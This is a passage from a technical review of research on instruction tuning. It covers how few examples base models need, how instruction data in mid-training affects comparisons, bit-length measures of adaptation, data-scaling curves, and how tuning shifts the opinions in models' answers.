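- The score of the end marker rises steadily with the length of the response, reaching 6 after 100 tokens. This stops the model from running on.
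- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every position. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, because the base model tended to refuse requests wrongly in sentences with such words. List markers, headings and exclamation marks get +1.
- Every token already used gets −1.5, which discourages repetition.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its tuned version, up from 2.4% without them. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%. None of the rules contains anything about what an instruction is or how to carry one out. This is strong evidence that a base model can already follow instructions and that tuning doesn't have to build the ability.

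The tuned model still won about three-quarters of the comparisons, so the rules don't replace tuning. Creating them also used some data, because Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the scores by hand while testing on a separate set of 56 instructions. Still, the result fits well with Zhao and colleagues' finding about URIAL's settings. In both cases, a base model improved a great deal when something outside its weights kept it from repeating itself.

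### Had the base models already seen instruction data?

The pretraining data could explain all of these results. If developers mixed instructions and responses into it, the "base" model had already been through a kind of instruction tuning, and we would expect a small intervention to bring the behavior back.

Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they tested two models because of it. Nobody outside Meta can be sure what data Llama 2 was pretrained on. The February 2024 version of OLMo 7B is a weaker model, but its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and did not intentionally include instruction data. As the table shows, the two models gave similar results, so deliberate instruction data isn't needed to explain why training on responses alone or on a narrow task works. This evidence doesn't cover the three rules, which Hewitt and colleagues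 tried only on Llama 2.

The reply also depends on the word "intentionally", because the ordinary web text OLMo was trained on will still have contained plenty of questions and answers. But this could help explain why the superficial alignment hypothesis might be true, more than it counts against it.

The objection is much stronger for newer models. Many developers now add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token but on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that a growing number of well-known models are trained on instruction data at this stage. According to the studies they review, even 1% of such data greatly reduces the instruction tuning needed afterwards.

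The OLMo models show how fast this changed. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens from the FLAN instruction collection in the mid-training data for OLMo 2. The mid-training mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 100 billion tokens, including 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from the instruction tuning data for Tülu 3. Those two sources contain about 16 million documents. Nearly 8 billion more tokens are synthetic reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on thousands of times as many instruction examples as LIMA, not counting the examples used to tune it afterward.

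Adding instruction data during pretraining has a large effect on how capable a base model appears. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled comparison at the Chinese video company Bilibili. The researchers continued pretraining one checkpoint of a model with 1.9 billion weights in two separate runs of 50,000 steps. Both runs used the same natural text, but one also included 7% instruction data.

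| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.8% | 59.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 12.8% | 28.9% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 12.2% | 18.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.2% | 57.8% |

Li and colleagues regard much of this gain as inflation of benchmark scores, large enough to change how models rank on public leaderboards. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from new skill and how much from familiarity with the form of test questions, and the same ambiguity makes instruction tuning hard to interpret. The score fell only on HellaSwag, the test closest to continuing ordinary text. Bilibili has released a full-sized model of each kind, so other researchers could repeat the prompting and rule experiments on a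 matched pair. That would test the objection better than comparing Llama with OLMo.

Developers have reasons besides benchmark scores to include instruction data. *OctoThinker* (2025) prepared models for reinforcement learning by training them on a mix of 89 parts web text, 10 parts questions and answers, and one part instruction data. After 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, these models performed better than those trained without the instruction data.

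*FineInstructions* (2026) used about 18 million templates, made from real users' requests, to turn web documents into billions of instruction–answer pairs, then pretrained a model from scratch on only those pairs. With the same number of training tokens, this model did better on tests of free-form answers than one pretrained the standard way. A model made this way has no base stage in the usual sense, so there is little point in asking how few examples it needs to become an assistant.

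The small example counts from 2023 and 2024 are therefore best read as findings about the base models of that time. A team that tunes a 2026 base model with a few hundred examples learns something useful about its own costs, but very little about how much instruction data the model needed in total.

### Counting bits instead of examples

So far this section has compared three prompted examples, 1,030 responses without instructions and a list of rules, and the number of examples is a poor common unit for them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure all of them in bits. Besides $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help, they define $C(T_\delta)$, the length without it. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

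$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

For a task such as solving math problems written in English, $C(T_\delta)$ is presumably very large, because the program would have to include a way of understanding English.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in three ways, which correspond to three kinds of evidence that people had offered for the hypothesis.

**Storing data.** The program contains some training examples and a script that tunes the model on them before it answers anything. To save space, it stores the examples in a compressed form that the model itself can decode. With this method, called arithmetic coding, each token takes about as many bits as its surprisal. The total length is then roughly

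$$\mathrm{len}(P) \approx \mathrm{len}(\text{script}) + \sum_t -\log_2 p_\theta(\text{token}_t)$$

Text that the model already expects costs almost nothing to store, so the length reflects how much of the data is new to it.

**Storing weights.** The program contains a small set of trained LoRA weights. For a weight matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, LoRA of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers, usually at 16 bits each. At rank 1, LoRA adds 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and a model has many such matrices.

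The program can store a compressed prompt with a few examples and leave the model's weights unchanged. URIAL is an example. Vergara-Browne and colleagues place the Stanford rules in the same family because those rules also change only how the program runs the model.

LIMA's dataset has about 750,000 tokens. If we assume that a model needs 2 bits per token on average, the compressed data would take 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. At 1 bit per token, it would take half that. Training for 15 epochs wouldn't make the program noticeably longer, because it has to store each example only once. At 2 bits per token, URIAL's prompt would take about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

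Without adaptation, the three models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits probably had nothing to do with mathematics. The shortest programs mostly worked by prompting the model, and the script for running a model with a stored prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If this program also used a prompt, the prompt took only about 650 bits, which at 2 bits per token is enough for perhaps two worked problems.

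A model can't learn arithmetic from 650 bits, so Olmo3-32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems. That ability can't have come from instruction data in mid-training, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, before the model was trained on the FLAN and Tülu data. Their experiment therefore avoids the strongest version of the objection to the earlier experiments.

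Improving further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, required a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long, and even the largest programs brought no substantial improvement after that. Translation showed a similar early jump. With 3,992 bits, Olmo3-7B went from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

Instruction following took more information than these examples might suggest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured it with IFEval, a benchmark of requests with rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas. The models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, about seven times the estimate for LIMA's whole dataset. IFEval tests something narrower than AlpacaEval does, since a helpful, well-organized answer can fail because it contains a comma. A base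 model therefore seems to need very little information to learn to act like an assistant, but much more to obey exact constraints reliably.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain on GSM8K or IFEval. Part of the reason may be that the developers' training data included material for both benchmarks, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

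### Does this answer the critics?

Lambert objects that performance keeps rising with more training, a claim that a 2024 study of power-law improvement also supports. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is to be expected, because the length of the program depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough for 72%, while a higher target may take far more information than anyone has yet supplied. The two sides can therefore both be right about the facts. But without a fixed threshold for "superficial", continued improvement no longer counts against the hypothesis, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would.

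Chen, Perin and colleagues raised another criticism in 2025. They trained only the model's output layer, found that this wasn't enough for good results on reasoning tasks, and concluded that learning to reason is more than superficial. The reply to this criticism is stronger. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did. Because the method is inefficient, its failure shows little about how much information a model lacks.

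The estimates are only upper bounds. The 4,358-bit program exists, so that much information is enough. The 10 million bits for IFEval is the shortest length the researchers found for that level of performance. A cleverer method could reduce it, so it shouldn't be read as the amount of information that following instructions requires. The researchers also can't calculate $I(T_\delta; \theta)$, because nobody knows the shortest program that solves these tasks without a language model.

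Program length also leaves out computing time and the data used to find the program, both of which matter to anyone building an assistant. A very short script could have a model practice for months on problems that it invents and checks itself, and the result would still count as a small adaptation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their LoRA weights for GSM8K on 395,000 examples, but they count only the contents of the finished program, which doesn't have to include any of those examples.

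## Which abilities keep improving with more examples?

Whether a dataset is large enough depends on how the model is tested. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% when the same base model was tuned on 1,000 GSM8K examples instead. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems using the LIMA paper's judging prompt, it rated the LIMA-tuned model's answers better 84.4% of the time and the other model's better 0.24% of the time.

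Style probably explains the judge's choice. Each GSM8K training solution is a few short sub-questions and calculations, while LIMA's responses are long and explanatory. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that 1,000 general examples were enough for mathematics.

Style may also explain some of the gap in accuracy, if the scoring program missed correct answers that the LIMA-tuned model gave in an unexpected layout. GPT-4o didn't always favor LIMA's style, however. On factual questions that take several steps, it preferred the model trained on 1,000 examples of the task by 57% to 20%, and that model was also more accurate (36% against 21%).

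### From 100 examples to 10,000

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how scores change as a dataset grows. They trained separate copies of three base models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, skipping the larger sizes when a dataset had too few examples. Every run lasted three epochs. The tests were GSM8K, the coding benchmark HumanEval+, IFEval's checkable instructions, and 100 multi-step questions from a dataset called SubQA. One asks which government position a certain film actress held, so the model has to identify the actress first.

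The scores roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of correct answers, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted for each model and task. If $1/b$ is 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26, and doubling the data multiplies it by about 1.07. The table shows the effect of ten times as much data, calculated from the published values of $b$.

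| Test and training data | Largest dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | × 1.52 | × 1.59 | × 1.35 |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | × 1.28 | × 1.35 | × 1.34 |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align) | 10,000 | × 1.38 | × 1.14 | × 1.10 |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 5,000 | × 1.26 | × 1.28 | × 1.21 |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 15,000 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 | × 1.12 |

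Llama 2 7B's curve for Conifer has an exponent of 0.1, with $a$ = 17.83. It gives a score of 28.3% at 100 examples and 35.6% at 1,000, so 900 more examples add 7.3 points. Another 9,000 examples would add 9.2 points, which is about an eighth as much per example.

The formula can't hold at either end of the range of dataset sizes. With no examples, it gives a score of zero, but base models usually get some questions right without any tuning. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, it passes 100% at about 280,000 examples, so actual scores must level off before that. Even between these extremes, five or six dataset sizes can't establish a power law, because a logarithmic curve looks almost the same when the exponent is this small.

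Every run had three epochs, so larger datasets also meant more training. With the batch sizes Raghavendra and colleagues used, 100 examples gave about 150 update steps and 7,500 gave about 1,400. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra steps, so training longer on a smaller dataset might have produced part of it.

The kind of data mattered at least as much as the amount. Dolly's prompts are ordinary questions, such as how to start running, while Conifer's contain many explicit constraints, like the prompts in IFEval. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B scores about 56% with 1,000 Conifer examples and 48% with 10,000 Dolly examples. The base model also mattered. For mathematics, the curve for Llama 3 70B reaches 69% with 1,000 examples, while the curve for the 8B model reaches only 62% with all 7,500.

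GSM8K's questions might have leaked into the pretraining data, so the researchers also tested the mathematics models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what Llama 3 learned from additional examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected its wrong answers after training it on 0, 100 and 1,000 examples and on the full dataset. GPT-4o then checked each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors and, in mathematics, for calculation errors. An answer could contain more than one kind of error.

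Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full dataset. After 100 examples, the model had learned to break a problem into sub-questions and put the final number where scoring required it, so its answers looked right at a glance, but many were still wrong.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a narrow format long before its accuracy stops improving. The accompanying statistical argument is much weaker. Across models trained on different amounts of mathematics data, the total number of mistakes correlated strongly with the number of reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98). But it also correlated strongly with format errors ($r^2$ = 0.93), and there were only four dataset sizes. Once the format is right, almost every wrong answer must contain a reasoning or calculation error, so total mistakes and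 reasoning errors would fall together whatever the cause.

The examples may have taught the model to reason, or they may only have brought out an ability it already had. The 545-byte program for Olmo3-32B suggests the second. In that case, thousands of worked solutions may mainly help a model use the ability consistently. The extra examples are useful either way to someone who needs a reliable model, but only new learning would contradict the superficial alignment hypothesis.

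Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether practice in reasoning carries over to new facts. They wrote 100 questions about news events after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends, and another 100 that needed one more step. For example, one direct question is which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and the harder version is who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version trained on older multi-step questions.

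With a description of the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the harder questions, a version tuned on LIMA's data answered 48%, and a version trained on reasoning practice questions answered 71%. When the researchers instead trained the models on the new facts, the base model reached 37% and the reasoning-trained version reached 55%. The practice questions had much the same layout as the test, which will have helped. But the reasoning-trained version's advantage can't have come from knowing more about the events, since its earlier training contained nothing about them and it answered only 27% without the new facts.

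### Can 817 examples teach competition mathematics?

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a dataset of about LIMA's size was enough for hard mathematics, which counts against the idea that reasoning needs many more examples than style does. After training on 817 problems with detailed solutions, the model scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems. Earlier models tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. s1, another project from early 2025, made a similar case with 1,000 reasoning examples.

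Ye and colleagues propose a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis for reasoning. In their version, examples show a model how to use what it already knows, provided it learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining and has room to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On this account, the number of examples needed depends on what the model learned in pretraining and how good the examples are, not directly on how hard the problems are.

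These conditions help reconcile LIMO with the power-law study. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama 2's entire pretraining used 1.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. If they are right, LIMO's 817 examples should do much less for a model like Llama 2 7B. Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models stay ahead at every dataset size, which is consistent with this.

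The researchers selected the 817 examples from tens of millions of problems. They first discarded those that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model could solve within a few attempts. They then kept only problems that DeepSeek R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong, and balanced the remainder across subjects. Rather than a base model, they tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

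Like LIMA's win over Alpaca, the comparison with larger datasets changes the quality of the examples as well as their number. It shows that a few hundred excellent solutions can improve a model more than 100,000 ordinary ones, but a set of 100,000 solutions as good as LIMO's might work better still. LIMO's score of 57.1% on the 2024 AIME was strong for its time, but by December 2025 the 7-billion-weight reasoning model in *Olmo 3* had scored 69.6% after SFT alone. On MATH it scored 94.4%, almost the same as LIMO. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a test of quantity, but it would make sense for MATH, the easier benchmark, to need fewer examples.

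### Software agents and long documents

Tasks with many steps give a model more to learn from each example. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained a model to fix bugs and add features in real software. Each example was a *trajectory*, the full record of a stronger model reading code, running commands, editing files and testing its changes until it submitted a solution. A trajectory could have up to 100 turns and 80,000 tokens. The training loss covered only the stronger model's reasoning and actions, not the output of the commands it ran.

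The starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solved 6.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose to 57.8% as Song and colleagues increased the training data to 60,000 trajectories. The increase was roughly logarithmic and leveled off after 48,000 trajectories. The trained model also needed fewer turns per task, about 94 instead of 115.

The figure of 60,000 may well include repeats, though. The paper's table lists only 52,845 successful trajectories before filtering and 12,567 after it. Training ran for five epochs, and five passes through 12,567 trajectories come to about 63,000. If the figure does include repeats, the leveling off after 48,000 would mean that the last pass added little, and it wouldn't show whether new trajectories would have helped.

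The starting score of 6.2% also comes from a different agent framework, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. Part of the rise may come from the change of framework, or from the model learning to use its tools correctly, which is closer to learning a format than to improving at programming. But these effects seem unlikely to explain most of a 50-point gain.

Choosing the right trajectories also mattered. Song and colleagues had their stronger models attempt each task several times, then dropped the tasks those models always solved or always failed. The model trained on the remaining data solved 57.8% of the benchmark, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of successful trajectories.

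*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied a different ability, answering questions from a long document that sets out unfamiliar rules or facts. The researchers changed the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and technical standards, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. A stronger model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered much better with the document than without it.

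Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an already tuned model, on random subsets of this data raised its score on CL-bench, where an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list. The score was 13.7% before training, 20.2% with 1,000 examples and 22.8% with all 9,625. It rose at every size tested and showed no sign of leveling off.

Even so, the first 1,000 examples accounted for 6.5 points of the 9.1-point gain. Training on nearly ten times as many multiplied the score by only 1.13, close to the weaker results in the power-law table. Changing the teacher model that wrote the answers made a bigger difference. When Kimi-K3 answered the same questions instead of Qwen3.8-2.4T, the score after training on the full dataset fell from 22.8% to 19.7%, even though Kimi-K3 itself scores higher on CL-bench.

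### Tasks outside the training data

All these curves measure performance on the task that the examples teach. More examples can improve performance on that task while leaving others unchanged or making them worse. In *PhysFieldBench*, Ma, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept images can interpret pictures of physical fields, such as the air pressure around a car or satellite images of a cyclone. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 18 kinds of question and held out six others. Each training response was just the letter of the correct option. Scores are scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 100.

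| Training examples | 18 trained tasks | 6 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 2.18 | 0.17 |
| 900 | 2.96 | 7.33 |
| 2,250 | 52.59 | 25.83 |
| 4,500 | 58.15 | 16.17 |

Doubling the data from 2,250 to 4,500 examples raised the score on the trained tasks by 5.6 points and lowered it on the held-out ones by 9.7. This may be because the model began to rely on features specific to the trained tasks. With all 4,500 examples, it was perfect at the trained task of comparing how strongly two substances diffuse in one dimension, but slightly worse than chance at the held-out two-dimensional version.

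The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. It amounts to roughly 15 more wrong answers out of 290, and each row of the table comes from one training run, so it could be chance. The larger dataset also meant twice as many update steps, because the number of epochs stayed the same. The table does clearly show that improvement needn't be smooth. Between 900 and 2,250 examples, the score on the trained tasks rose from almost nothing to more than 50. A power law with an exponent near 0.1 wouldn't predict that jump, and a team that stopped at 900 examples would have thought the method had failed.

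Other kinds of training generalized better to the held-out tasks. Ma and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 1,012 examples with written-out reasoning, and it scored 22.3 on those tasks. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 more examples, none of them from the held-out tasks, raised the score to 33.3. Ma and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison with the single-letter training, because the amount of data and the response format both differed.

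The variety of instructions in the training data may matter more than the number of examples when a model has to follow unfamiliar instructions. *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025) tested this with an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string, such as replacing "aa" with "bac". Small models were trained from scratch on one million examples each, and only the number of different rules in those examples varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules regardless of how many examples of each rule they had seen, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded even with few examples per rule.

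Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a base model for programming. Trained on 20,000 coding examples, it averaged 64.2% on four coding tests. Adding 55,000 more coding examples raised the average to 66.4%, but replacing 2,000 of the original 20,000 with general instructions from Alpaca raised it to 67.1%. Replacing 5,000 gave 64.5%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a few thousand examples of a different kind can help more than tens of thousands of the same kind. This may partly explain why LIMA's developers saw no benefit from more Stack Exchange data.

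### How many examples developers use now

Developers of several openly documented models have used far more SFT examples than LIMA did. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 used 939,000 examples for SFT, then 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. The SFT total is close to the million or so examples in Tülu 3 and the 800,000 in DeepSeek R1's second round of SFT.

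Developers probably collect so many examples partly because a general assistant needs many skills. If mathematics, coding, tool use and work with long documents each keep improving with thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and the examples for one skill don't help much with another, the total is large. A developer who wants only a pleasant chat model has much less reason to collect that many.

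Examples have also become much cheaper than the ones LIMA's developers wrote by hand. In the two 2026 studies of software agents and long documents, stronger models produced the responses, and programs or other models checked them. Wu and colleagues used no human annotators. At such low cost, even a small improvement can justify another 10,000 examples.

SFT also has to teach reasoning models to write longer responses. *Olmo 3* describes the purpose of SFT as training the base model to write out explicit reasoning that leads to accurate answers. After this stage, the 7B model already had most of its final mathematical performance. Preference training and reinforcement learning then raised its 2024 AIME score from 69.6% to 71.6% and its MATH score from 94.4% to 95.1%.

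SFT can also make later reinforcement learning more effective. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning alone raised the CL-bench score from 13.7% to 16.9%, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning brought it to 24.6%. They suggest that reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reward, and that after SFT, a model already produces answers that sometimes meet most of a task's requirements.

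## Does the content of answers change after the format has been learned?

A model tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples starts answering requests long before the run ends, so most of the training must change something else. Some of that change is better reasoning or coding, but extra examples can also change the opinions and recommendations in the model's answers, even if the developers only wanted it to respond like an assistant. *Becoming self-instruct*, by Waseem AlShikh and colleagues at the company Writer, was an early test of this. They tuned two LLaMA models and scored format and content separately. The format score leveled off after about 8,000 examples, and most of the change in content came later.

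### Scoring the format

AlShikh and colleagues begin by imagining someone who can reach a model only through an API and must find out whether it is instruction-tuned. Knowledge tests may not help, because a lightly tuned model can score about the same as its base. The simplest way is to chat with the model and see whether it replies, even to half a question.

To measure this, the researchers took the first instruction and response from each dialogue in OpenAssistant, a public collection written by people. They joined the two into one text and cut it at different points. A cut at the boundary gives back the original pair. An earlier cut leaves a fragment such as "What if" on the left, and the rest of the question and the response on the right. The researchers distinguish six combinations and illustrate them with a question about people with 40 legs.

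| Text the model receives | Text the model writes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "What if people had 40 legs?" | A joke about human centipedes setting world records | Answer |
| "What if" | A request for the rest of the question | Answer |
| "What if" | "people had 40 legs?" | Continuation |
| "What if" | "people had 40 legs?" and then the joke | Continuation |
| "What if people had 40 legs?" | "What if people had 3 eyes?" | Continuation |
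| "What if people had 40 legs?" | The question about 3 eyes and then a joke about sunglasses | Continuation |

The left-hand pieces became a test set of 7,340 instructions, about half of them fragments. The right-hand pieces became training data for a classifier, a small BERT model that labels a response without seeing the instruction. On held-out data, its accuracy was 0.970. The *Instruction Following Score* (IFS) is the share of a model's responses that the classifier labels as answers:

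$$\mathrm{IFS} = \frac{\text{responses labeled as answers}}{\text{all responses}}$$

A wrong answer still counts, and one of the published examples claims that cut onions release sulfuric acid.

The classifier's recall was 0.925, so it missed 7.5% of the genuine answers in the held-out data. A model that answered every instruction might therefore score only about 0.93. Higher scores are possible, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.97 on complete instructions, but a model that reaches 0.9 or 0.95 overall has very little room to improve. GPT-4 scored 0.88.

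Oddly, GPT-2, an old base model with no instruction tuning, scored higher (0.68) than OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-003 (0.62). It also scored almost the same on fragments (0.67) as on complete instructions (0.70), which suggests the classifier was responding to something in GPT-2's prose rather than to whether GPT-2 had treated the prompt as a request.

The same table's scores for LLaMA 13B (0.81) and LLaMA 33B (0.74) are almost certainly a copying mistake. Both rows, including the separate scores for fragments and complete instructions, are identical to rows in another table for the same models with a prompt suffix. Without the suffix, the two models scored 0.31 and 0.33. If correct, the higher scores would suggest that larger base models already follow instructions, since they are more than twice LLaMA 7B's 0.34.

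The correct figures show how much a prompt can do without training. The researchers tried the Alpaca template both as a full wrapper around the instruction and as a short suffix after it.

| Base model | No added text | Suffix only | Full wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

### A hundred questions of taste

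To test content, AlShikh and colleagues wanted a trait that a model could pick up from chat data but that was unrelated to whether it replied. They chose what they call objectiveness and wrote a set of 100 questions, ObjecQA, to test it. The questions include whether cats or dogs are the ultimate pet, whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and whether the model would rather live in a city or the countryside.

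GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each response subjective or objective, with one example of each in its prompt. A response that picks a side counts as subjective. A response counts as objective if it sets out the range of possible answers, points to missing context, or declines to choose, so a careful comparison of cats and dogs scores the same as a flat refusal to discuss them. A model with a high score therefore has no strong preferences, or at least doesn't express any.

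The researchers then tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on gpt4all v1.3-groovy, which a length limit reduced to about 410,000 examples. For both models, IFS settled between 0.9 and 0.95 after about 8,000 examples. The larger model may have reached 0.9 sooner, though the researchers note that they compared only two models. ObjecQA rose mostly after the 8,000 mark, fastest just after it, and kept rising long after IFS had flattened. They call the two stages "format-infusion" and "knowledge-infusion".

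The order is not very striking, because 8,000 examples are only 2% of the dataset, and almost anything a model learns slowly will be learned mostly from the other 98%. The steep rise right after the plateau is more interesting, but the evidence for it is a plotted curve for two models, with no repeated runs.

The format score also measures only whether the model replies to the prompt or continues it. Once nearly every response counts as a reply, the score can't show further changes in length, tone or layout. So the model may still have been learning format during the stage that the researchers attribute to knowledge.

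### Stopping when the format score levels off

Early stopping means ending a training run when some measure stops improving, usually the loss on held-out examples. AlShikh and colleagues suggest using IFS instead. A developer would save checkpoints during the run, score each one's responses to the same set of instructions, and stop once the score leveled off. The researchers hope the resulting "tone-instruct" model would answer like an assistant but otherwise stay close to its base, so that people could use it to query what the base learned in pretraining.

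The paper did not test whether the content of answers changes after the format has been learned. A direct test would compare the checkpoint at 8,000 examples with the fully trained model on factual questions. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that stopping early preserves any knowledge. The paper's prompting results suggest a simpler alternative that leaves the weights unchanged: LLaMA 33B prompted with the full wrapper scored 0.87, about the same as GPT-4.

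Stopping training once a model has learned the format can also prevent useful learning. The mathematics models that Raghavendra and colleagues trained had learned the format after 100 examples, so a developer who stopped then would have had a model that produced well-formatted but wrong solutions.

Held-out loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies language-model agents trained to imitate a stronger model. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered task success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. A flat format score or a rising loss is a good reason to stop only if format or loss is what the developer cares about.

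### One trait, taught by one dataset

ObjecQA measures content, since "dogs" and "it depends" are different answers. But AlShikh and colleagues chose to measure objectiveness because they expected the data to teach it. They had not inspected the dataset in detail, and they call the choice arbitrary and a guess that turned out well. So the rising score shows that the model came to resemble its training responses in one respect. It doesn't show how far the model has moved from pretraining in general, which would require comparing its probabilities with the base model's over many kinds of text.

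The history of the dataset makes it likely that the trait came from ChatGPT. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) report collecting roughly a million responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo in one week of March 2023 and removing those in which it had refused to answer. According to its *Model Card for GPT4All-J*, Nomic AI later removed every example containing the phrase "AI language model" in version 1.1 of the data, and also removed apologies for being unable to answer in version 1.2.

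These filters probably removed many of the stock disclaimers that ChatGPT gave when users asked about its preferences. If so, the LLaMA models may have learned objectiveness from ChatGPT's balanced answers. But version 1.3, used here, added Dolly and ShareGPT, and the ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT could have brought the disclaimers back.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with both scores. The closest is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during tuning. It used 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The researchers sampled five responses per question at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response was supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

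They trained the same base models separately on Alpaca and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and similar models. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral response by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of each dataset, since 72.3% of the relevant examples the researchers sampled from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

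This is strong evidence that tuning changes content, and that the data determines the direction. It also shows that ObjecQA is weak as a general measure. A test of neutrality alone would have found almost no shift in the model trained on Alpaca, although the model's stance on immigration was changing. If AlShikh and colleagues had tuned LLaMA on the writing of opinionated columnists, its ObjecQA score would presumably have fallen.

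Bhatia and colleagues describe the shift as happening very early in training, which is compatible with the earlier result but doesn't confirm the separate stages. On WildChat, "early" means about 9% of a run with 255,751 examples and three epochs, or roughly 69,000 presentations, more than eight times the point at which IFS leveled off. They saved the first checkpoint after 64,000 presentations on WildChat and 12,800 on Alpaca, so it's impossible to tell from their data whether the model learned to answer before its stances moved.

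### Is a balanced answer new knowledge?

The name "knowledge-infusion" is hard to defend, because a model doesn't need to learn anything about pets to say that the choice between cats and dogs depends on the owner.

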